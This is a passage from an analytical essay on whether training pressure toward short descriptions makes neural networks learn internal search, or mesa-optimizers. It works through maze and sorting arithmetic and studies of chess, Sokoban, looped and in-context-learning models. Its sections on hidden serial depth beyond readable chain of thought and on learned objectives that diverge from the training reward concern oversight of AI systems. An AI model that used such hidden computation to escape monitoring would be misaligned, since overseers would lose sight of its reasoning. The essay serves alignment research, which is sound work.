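In the maze example at the start, the 3,000-bit search program was longer than the list of turns for a single maze. To give the argument a better chance, suppose a general maze solver takes only 600 bits. The route still passes 1,000 junctions with two ways forward at each, so the list takes 1,000 bits. The network trains on this one maze and receives it as input, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Now suppose the network also stores 1,000,000 bits of unrelated, patternless data, such as telephone numbers.

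| Part of the description | With the list of turns (bits) | With the general solver (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the maze | 1,000 | 600 |
| Unrelated stored data | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 1,000,600 |

The solver is 400 bits shorter with or without the telephone numbers. If R is the length of the unrelated data, then

(1,000 + R) − (600 + R) = 400

for every R. At least 99.9% of either description consists of telephone numbers, so the share of stored data reveals almost nothing about how the network finds its way through the maze.

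The cancellation holds only if neither the list nor the solver helps describe the other data. If the network also had to plan delivery routes, it could use parts of the solver for both tasks, and the saving would exceed 400 bits. If the stored data included the list of turns, the list would take no extra space and the solver would save nothing.

Stored data can even strengthen the pressure to replace the list with the solver. A network with room for 2,000 bits that trains only on the maze can hold the list easily, so its limited capacity creates no pressure to learn the solver. If a network with room for 1,000,600 bits trains on both the maze and the telephone numbers, it can store everything only by using the solver. With the list, it would have to leave out 400 bits, or about 17 telephone numbers, and its training loss would be higher.

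### Whether training would pursue such a small saving

The saving is still 400 bits, but that is now only 0.04% of the total. An optimizer that stopped within 1% of the shortest description could leave 10,000 bits unsaved, 25 times what the solver saves. Real optimizers can do much worse. On the parity task, Shaw and colleagues' optimizer stopped at a description about 3,200 times as long as the one they had compiled by hand.

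A saving that is only a small percentage of the total length could still affect which behaviour training produces. Weight decay acts on each weight separately, so it shrinks the weights that hold the route just as strongly however much the rest of the network stores. If training chose behaviours in proportion to their volume in weight space, each bit saved would double a behaviour's probability, and saving 400 bits would be an overwhelming advantage at any total length.

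Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a formula in which total length can matter. They trained Transformers on fixed sets of tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. A network could memorize the training urns and identify which one the balls came from, or estimate the mix from the draws, which works for any urn. Memorizing gave a lower training loss but required a longer description.

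They assume that a strategy with a description of K bits has an initial probability proportional to

2^(−K^β),

where β is a constant that they fitted to the networks' behaviour. If β is 1, the maze solver is 2^400 times as probable as the list, however much else the network stores. Suppose instead that β is 0.5 (an invented value). The solver is then about 140 times as probable when the network stores only the route, but only 1.15 times as probable when it also stores the million bits, because the square roots of 1,001,000 and 1,000,600 differ by just 0.2.

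Wurgaft and colleagues did not add unrelated data, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the formula should apply to a whole network or to each task separately. If it applies to the whole network and β is below 1, stored data would weaken the preference for the solver even though they cancel out of the difference in description length.

The saving also loses value as the price of a bit falls, and it is worth nothing when capacity is spare.

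### What the solver receives and what it must store

So far the network has received the maze as input. If it receives only a signal to start, the solver needs a stored map. A large square grid of n cells has roughly 2^(1.7n) possible mazes in which exactly one route connects any two cells, so specifying one takes about 1.7 bits per cell, or about 17,000 bits for 10,000 cells. The map and solver together take about 17,600 bits, while the list of turns still takes 1,000.

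No improvement to the solver would change this result. The map and the solver together describe the route, so they can't be shorter than the route's shortest description. A patternless list of turns is already close to that length. The solver could still be worthwhile if the maze had a short description. If a 300-bit program had generated the maze, that program and the solver would together take 900 bits.

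A stored map becomes more useful when the network has to answer many questions about the same maze. A table that gives the correct direction from every cell to one exit contains the same information as the map, about 17,000 bits. Separate tables for 100 exits would take 1,700,000 bits, but one map and the solver would still take 17,600.

| Task | Stored answers (bits) | Solver and any stored map (bits) |
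|---|---|---|
| One route, maze supplied as input | 1,000 | 600 |
| One route, maze not supplied | 1,000 | 17,600 |
| Directions from every cell to one exit, maze not supplied | 17,000 | 17,600 |
| Directions from every cell to 100 exits, maze not supplied | 1,700,000 | 17,600 |
| Routes through 1,000 different mazes, all supplied as input | 1,000,000 | 600 |

The last row favours the argument for mesa-optimizers most. The lookup table grows by 1,000 bits with each maze, plus the bits needed to recognize that maze, while the solver stays the same length.

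A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' forum post proposed a game that shows the same contrast. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the string with its scrambled version. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. The commenter offered the game as a task in which rules of thumb cannot replace search.

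When the game starts from an empty string, however, a lookup table for a complete winning or losing plan can take only 31 bits, far fewer than a program that includes SHA-256. The table fixes the first player's moves, so only the opponent's choices create different positions. The first player must therefore move in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 positions, and the table needs one bit for each. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. If that string has 256 bits, a full table would need about 10⁷⁷ rows, so a program that tries all 1,024 sequences of moves is much shorter.

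Hubinger and colleagues have a separate argument for search in varied environments, which does not depend on premise 2. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can apply P bits, and it needs f(x) of them to produce a model that can itself apply x bits to each case. The rest goes into tuning the model for N kinds of case, each of which needs a different policy. The total for each case is

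(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that a model capable of 20 bits of search takes 10,000 bits of training to produce. If there are 100 kinds of case, spending those 10,000 bits on tuning instead would give 100 bits per case, which is better than 20 bits of search. If there are 10,000 kinds, tuning would give only one bit per case, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For example, a commenter doubts that the training needed to produce a given amount of search is independent of the environment, since a good search has to include knowledge about its domain. Still, evidence of weak compression pressure would not affect this argument.

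### A stored graph that supports new answers

A network can also apply a general ability to facts it has stored. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks that had to store a maze-like graph in their weights. Many separate paths of equal length led out from one central node. The training data listed every link between neighbouring nodes and, for 75% of the paths, gave the correct first step from the centre toward the far end. The networks then had to give the first step for the remaining paths.

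The networks did so with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They had arranged their internal vectors so that nodes on the same path lay close together. A single comparison between vectors could then pick out the right first step, although no training example connected the two ends of that path. Looking up neighbours one link at a time would have meant tracing up to ten links back to the centre, which researchers expect to be very hard to learn from the final answer alone.

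This arrangement is not necessarily shorter than a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a table of links for such a graph takes between one and two times as many bits as the arrangement, depending on the network's design. The arrangement still appeared when they trained networks only on the links, and when they switched off weight decay. It also took longer to learn. On a very small graph, a network with fixed vectors stored the links in two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100. The researchers leave the cause partly open but suspect that it is gradient descent's tendency to pick up the broadest patterns in a graph.

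A network that stores many facts may therefore also be able to combine them in new ways. But the result also means that finding structure in place of a lookup table does not by itself show that training was shortening a description.

### What one can infer from the amount stored

Heavy memorization does not necessarily imply weak compression pressure. The maze calculation shows this for an ideal compressor, and Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) show something similar for trained models in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their setting, most training labels follow a simple rule and the rest are random "facts". They tested each model on the random labels from training and on new inputs where only the rule applied.

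With 10% random labels, a linear classifier could not both fit the random labels and predict new cases well, at any strength of weight penalty. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. A more flexible model, equivalent to an infinitely wide network with a fixed random first layer, could fit the random labels almost perfectly and still predict new cases well. At its best setting, it got 20.3% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. Both error rates were this high because there were only about 2.2 training examples per input dimension. Mathematically, one component of the model follows the rule and another stores the exceptions.

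In a controlled comparison, however, more memorization can indicate weaker pressure. When Farné and colleagues strengthened the penalty without changing the data or the model, the linear classifier recalled fewer random labels. An objector could therefore get evidence about the pressure by comparing two networks of the same size, trained on the same text for the same number of passes. Comparing a small network with a large one doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Stored copies of data that a network could easily generate from a rule it already has would also be evidence against strong pressure, whatever the network's size.

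Inferring strong compression pressure from little memorization is no safer. A network may store little because it is small, because it sees each item only once, or because its data contain few patternless items. The Apertus models recalled very little repeated text after training with a loss that skipped some tokens, even though that loss has no penalty for long descriptions. Tests of exact recall can also miss stored text.

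The inference from strong pressure to a general procedure holds up better, but only if the procedure, together with everything else it needs, such as a map, is shorter than the stored answers, and only if training can reach it. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent moves through the space of possible models in small steps, so it may miss an algorithm surrounded by models that perform badly. They add that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. So a 600-bit solver might be the shortest description and still never emerge from training.

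### Whether cheap capacity removes the pressure

The strongest objection is that the pressure to save bits weakens as networks grow. If a large network stores items that save very few bits, using extra capacity must carry little penalty, so replacing a 1,000-bit list with a 600-bit solver gains almost nothing.

Some experiments support this case. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that models too small to memorize their training data learned rules that extended to new arithmetic problems, while larger models tended to memorize the answers and match patterns. It proposes that this happens because limited capacity biases a model toward short descriptions, and that this bias weakens as capacity grows.

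Wurgaft and colleagues offer a more quantitative version, a formula with only three fitted constants per setting. It closely predicted the balance between memorizing and generalizing, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 in all three kinds of task they studied. When they widened the networks, memorization became more common and the fitted value of β fell exponentially. They infer that larger models may penalize complexity less. The fit alone can't establish that, because larger networks may also memorize faster, as Song and Ye found, and a fitted constant could absorb that difference in speed.

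A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post applied the same reasoning to search. The commenter suspected that if a chess-playing network contained something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way would no longer need it and could rely on a large collection of rules of thumb. Those rules would still not be a table of every position, since chess has far too many for any network to store.

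One reply is that a network may have room to store a lookup table, but the table won't help on new inputs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with about 280 million parameters could store the routes through a million mazes. If every training maze is new, none of those routes helps with the next one. The ordinary training loss then favours a general procedure, even if nothing penalizes the length of the table. This reply is strongest when the data are varied and the network sees them once, and weakest when it sees a small set of problems repeatedly.

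Networks can also favour rules on repeated data when they have room for a table, as some of the small networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* did. The larger ones memorized first and then learned the rule, although they already had at least 99% of the training answers right and so had few errors left to correct. Farné and colleagues' flexible model also learned the rule, despite having unlimited width. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks often began with the general strategy even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss, and they switched to memorizing disproportionately later as the number of tasks grew.

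In the essay *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that simplicity continues to matter in large models. As models grow, their error on new data can fall, rise near the smallest size that can fit all the training data, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Beyond that size, a larger model can't improve its fit to the training data, so Hubinger attributes its better predictions to the implicit bias of training. If that bias favours simplicity, then among models that fit their data perfectly, larger ones are simpler. He suspects that some measure of their "essential complexity" would be lower, though he does not expect their weights to have a shorter literal description, because weights contain a lot of noise.

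Hubinger applies this only to models that fit their training data perfectly, and he accepts that larger models can be more complex before that point. Language models trained in a single pass over far more text than they can store are usually still at that earlier stage, where limited capacity puts some pressure on them to compress. His argument therefore matters most for networks with spare capacity, where the objector's case is strongest. One commenter replies that the second fall in error appears only after very long training, and that developers who stop training when held-out performance stops improving would not see it.

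Another commenter questions whether the implicit bias favours short descriptions at all. It may favour smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with the input. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, while a smooth curve that wanders at random can take many bits to describe. Rounding a network's weights shortens its description without making it smoother, and weight decay makes it smoother without shortening its description. Learning speed or smoothness could also explain why a network learned a rule in the experiments with spare capacity. The commenter adds that even if training finds compressible functions and mesa-optimizers are compressible, training need not find a mesa-optimizer.

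## Asking whether the compressed procedure would be a search

Suppose training does replace stored answers with a general procedure wherever the data allow it. The argument for mesa-optimizers still needs another step, because a procedure can be general without comparing any candidates. A trained model can produce its answers in at least four ways:

- a table lists the output for each input;
- a set of heuristics combines rules of thumb, each of which helps on some inputs and fails on others;
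- a direct algorithm computes the answer by fixed steps and contains no objective;
- a search generates candidates and selects one that scores well.

Only a model that searches is a mesa-optimizer.

### Four ways to sort ten numbers

Sorting shows how much these methods can differ in length and running time. The program lengths below are invented but plausible, and the other figures follow from the task.

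| Method | Length (bits) | Work for ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Table with an entry for every possible order | 79,000,000 | One lookup |
| Heuristic that places each number by its rough size | 600 | Ten placements, often slightly wrong |
| Merge sort | 1,200 | At most 25 comparisons |
| Search that tries orderings until one is sorted | 400 | Up to 3,628,800 orderings |

Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones without ever testing whether a whole list is in order. The search program consists almost entirely of that test, which is its objective.

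A learner that minimized length alone would choose the search. For 20 numbers, however, merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons, while the search may have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. Some direct algorithms are also almost as short as the search. One repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order and sorts ten numbers in at most 45 swaps. Even a mild limit on running time would therefore rule out the search here.

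### Limited steps and repeated weights

Description length favours this kind of search only if running time is unlimited, and a neural network's is fixed. Each layer works on the results of the previous one, so a network with 100 layers has 100 rounds of computation per output and can't test millions of orderings one after another. It could test some in parallel, but that would take up capacity that could have computed a better answer in another way.

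Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for the number of steps that a network can carry out in sequence. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates each combine two numbers, and count the gates on the longest path. For a standard Transformer, the depth is about

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms arise because a circuit can add n numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds.

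A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 has a depth of 5,160 when processing a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling its width adds less than 5% to the depth but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Widening a model therefore adds far more room for stored items than depth for a search. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models and does not exceed 17,000 in any that reason in text.

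The second problem is that a plain feed-forward network cannot loop. A program can store the steps of a loop once and repeat them, but in this kind of network each weight acts once per output, so every repetition needs its own copy of the steps. If one round of a search takes 600 bits, 20 rounds take 12,000. That is more than a 1,000-bit list of turns for one maze, but far less than the million bits needed to list the turns for 1,000 mazes. Gradient descent must also find each copy separately, because nothing ties the weights in one layer to those in another. A Transformer reuses its weights at every token, but it processes the tokens in parallel, so a layer does not run again on its own result.

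Direct algorithms that contain loops have the same problem, though they often need fewer repetitions. The objection is weakest for tasks with few regularities, such as solving new random mazes, because heuristics do badly on them. The objection also does not settle whether a network might pursue an objective without searching. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off without considering alternatives.

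### Loops, recurrence and written steps

One reply is that many networks do reuse their weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to its own earlier results. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. A looped Transformer also reuses weights, by running some of its layers several times. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, for eight layers of processing. The essay argues that looping lets a model use the same knowledge more often, while adding a layer also gives it room to store more.

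Experiments support that distinction. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared small models that ran their layers once to models of the same size that ran them four times. Both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping did not increase storage capacity.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared a 24-layer model with a billion parameters to looped models that did the same amount of computation with fewer distinct layers and only a fraction of the parameters. The looped models were worse than the full model at predicting text and answering questions from memory, but much better on tests of simple reasoning steps.

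*CHASE* (2026) found a similar advantage on a modular-arithmetic task with a different type of network. Three looped models each had 24 layers' worth of computation. The one that ran 4 layers six times did best, followed by the one that ran 6 layers four times and then the one that ran 12 layers twice.

These results fit the idea that reusing weights favours general procedures over stored answers. They are less informative about search, because modular arithmetic does not require comparing candidates, and a direct algorithm benefits from a loop just as a search does.

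Another reply is that a language model can write out intermediate steps as text and read them. Suppose the 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so the model can carry out about 5 million steps in sequence. It also uses the same weights for every token, so they need to hold only a way to propose and judge candidates, while the text records which ones the model has tried.

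A search of this kind is easier to observe than one inside the network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposed measuring the longest stretch of computation that does not pass through something readable, such as text. By that measure, the model in the example has a depth of 5,160 however long it reasons. The measure does not guarantee that the text is understandable, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore whether later training has garbled it.

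Looping increases the hidden depth directly. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped Transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models possible. That would allow a longer internal search, but still one far too short to try millions of candidates in turn.

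### Whether speed favours precomputed answers

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a penalty on running time would make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a model that uses heuristics worked out during training runs faster than one that searches afresh for every input. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

The prediction is most convincing when the inputs are few or easy to anticipate. In a game with a fixed start and a predictable opponent, a fast program needs only the list of winning moves. But if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a table would need an entry for every function. Repeatedly stepping downhill, as gradient descent does, may be about the fastest method that works for all of them. If so, the fastest program is an optimizer, and the conjecture fails for this task.

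Ordinary training also has no penalty on running time. A standard network uses all its layers on every input, so a search that fits within them takes no longer than a heuristic. But the search takes up space in those layers that other computations could use. Whether search is worth that space depends on the task, so we need to look at what trained networks do.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero offers a partial test because its neural network, normally combined with a hand-written tree search, can also choose moves by itself. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and playing alone it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

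Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined how this network solves puzzles. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that the network solved but a weaker version did not. These puzzles are hard to solve with simple heuristics, so the network was more likely to be looking ahead.

The network represents each square of the board separately. Jenner and colleagues replaced its internal values for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less likely it was to choose the correct move. In the tenth layer, replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, equivalent on average to lowering a 50% probability to 13%. The largest average effect among the other squares was equivalent to lowering 50% to 37%, excluding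 the first move's destination and the square that had been altered in the other position.

They also found a connection that carries information from this future square back to the destination of the first move. Cutting it by setting a single number to zero substantially reduced the probability the network gave the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's move after next from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

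This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but looking ahead along one line of play is not a search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. The network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. To be searching, the network would also have to score those sequences and choose between them.

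Heuristics operate alongside the look-ahead and sometimes override it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would produce if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the correct move, but the full network gave a different one. They collected 8,648 such puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

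The network showed the same signs of look-ahead on the puzzles it failed. The correct line usually began with or led to a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers shift toward safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

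The network is trained to predict how often the tree search would explore each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective did not favor the safe moves. Such positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference for safety works well in more typical ones. Finding a search-like procedure inside a network therefore doesn't show that the procedure determines what the network does.

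These experiments show look-ahead and heuristics in the same network, but they did not test whether it also contains a table of stored answers, such as memorized positions or openings.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. It has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Each layer applies the same small filters at every square, so the network can repeat a step of planning across the board without extra weights.

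Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the network's internal values and showed that changing a plan changed what the network did. The network formed plans in a way that resembled a search working forward and backward at once. Plans also appeared at the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time to compute. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra steps help by keeping the network from making a greedy move before its plan has settled, and the network sometimes gets this extra time by pacing back and forth.

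Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network keeps 96 maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them record planned moves. A high value on a square in one of these channels means, for example, that the network plans to push a box right from there. The network builds its plan as follows:

1. Some filters start short path segments at the boxes and targets.
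2. Others extend the segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and remove it.
4. If several paths remain for a box, they suppress one another until the strongest is left.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 planning channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the filters responsible for the last step left both paths active.

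The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, it could solve a 40-by-40 level, which a table of memorized levels could not do. Some of the other channels support heuristics for choosing the next move, so here too planning and heuristics coexist. The experiments did not test whether the network had also memorized particular levels.

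This is the clearest of these examples of learned search, because the network generates several paths, discards some and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and argue that the strength of a path acts as an internal estimate of its value. That estimate differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because path strength does not reflect length. The network tends to select short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

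It is therefore less clear that the network represents an objective than that it plans. If the first path to connect usually wins, the process partly resembles a direct algorithm that spreads outward from a starting point until it reaches the goal, but the pruning and the competition between paths go beyond such an algorithm. The result also fits the replies about running time, because the search appeared in a network that reuses its weights, on a task where shortcuts often fail.

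### From memorized tasks to a general method

Other experiments varied how much a network would have to memorize. They concern in-context learning, in which a trained model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained Transformers on linear regression. Each input gave pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next answer. When training included few different rules, the networks behaved as if they had memorized them all, but with many rules they switched to a general method that also worked for new ones.

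Wurgaft and colleagues found the same switch in regression, in a classification task and in the urn task described earlier. In the urn task, the memorizing method scores each stored urn by how well it explains the draws so far, then averages the urns' predictions, weighted by score. The general method only counts how often each type of ball has been drawn. If there are eight types and 5 of the first 20 draws were red, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(20 + 8), or about 21%.

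Storing 1,000 urns might take 70,000 bits, at 10 bits for each of the seven proportions needed to describe an urn. The counting rule has the same length however many urns there are. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice between the two methods as a trade between loss and complexity. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorizing, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates. At first N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favors the general method. As training continues, the loss term grows and can eventually outweigh the complexity term, which favors memorizing.

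The switch happens when the two terms are equal, at a time proportional to (ΔK/ΔL)^(1/(1−α)). For illustration, if α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch take four times as long. With enough different tasks, the two methods make almost the same predictions, so ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen. Raventós and colleagues concluded that with many tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the general method, but Wurgaft and colleagues still saw a slow drift toward memorizing.

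Stored answers and a general method can therefore coexist in one network. Near the switch, the networks' predictions closely matched a weighted average of the two methods. This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can favour a general method over stored tasks, but not that the general method is a search. In the urn task, the memorizing method compares candidates by scoring every stored urn against the draws, while the shorter general method uses a formula instead.

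Regression is harder to classify because Wurgaft and colleagues compared predictions and did not examine the steps inside the network. A network could calculate the regression answer directly or approach it by repeatedly improving an estimate. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that Transformers doing this task optimize the regression loss internally and are therefore mesa-optimizers. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this is not agentic behaviour. Such a network would fit a line to the examples in its input, whereas the Sokoban network chooses actions that change its surroundings.
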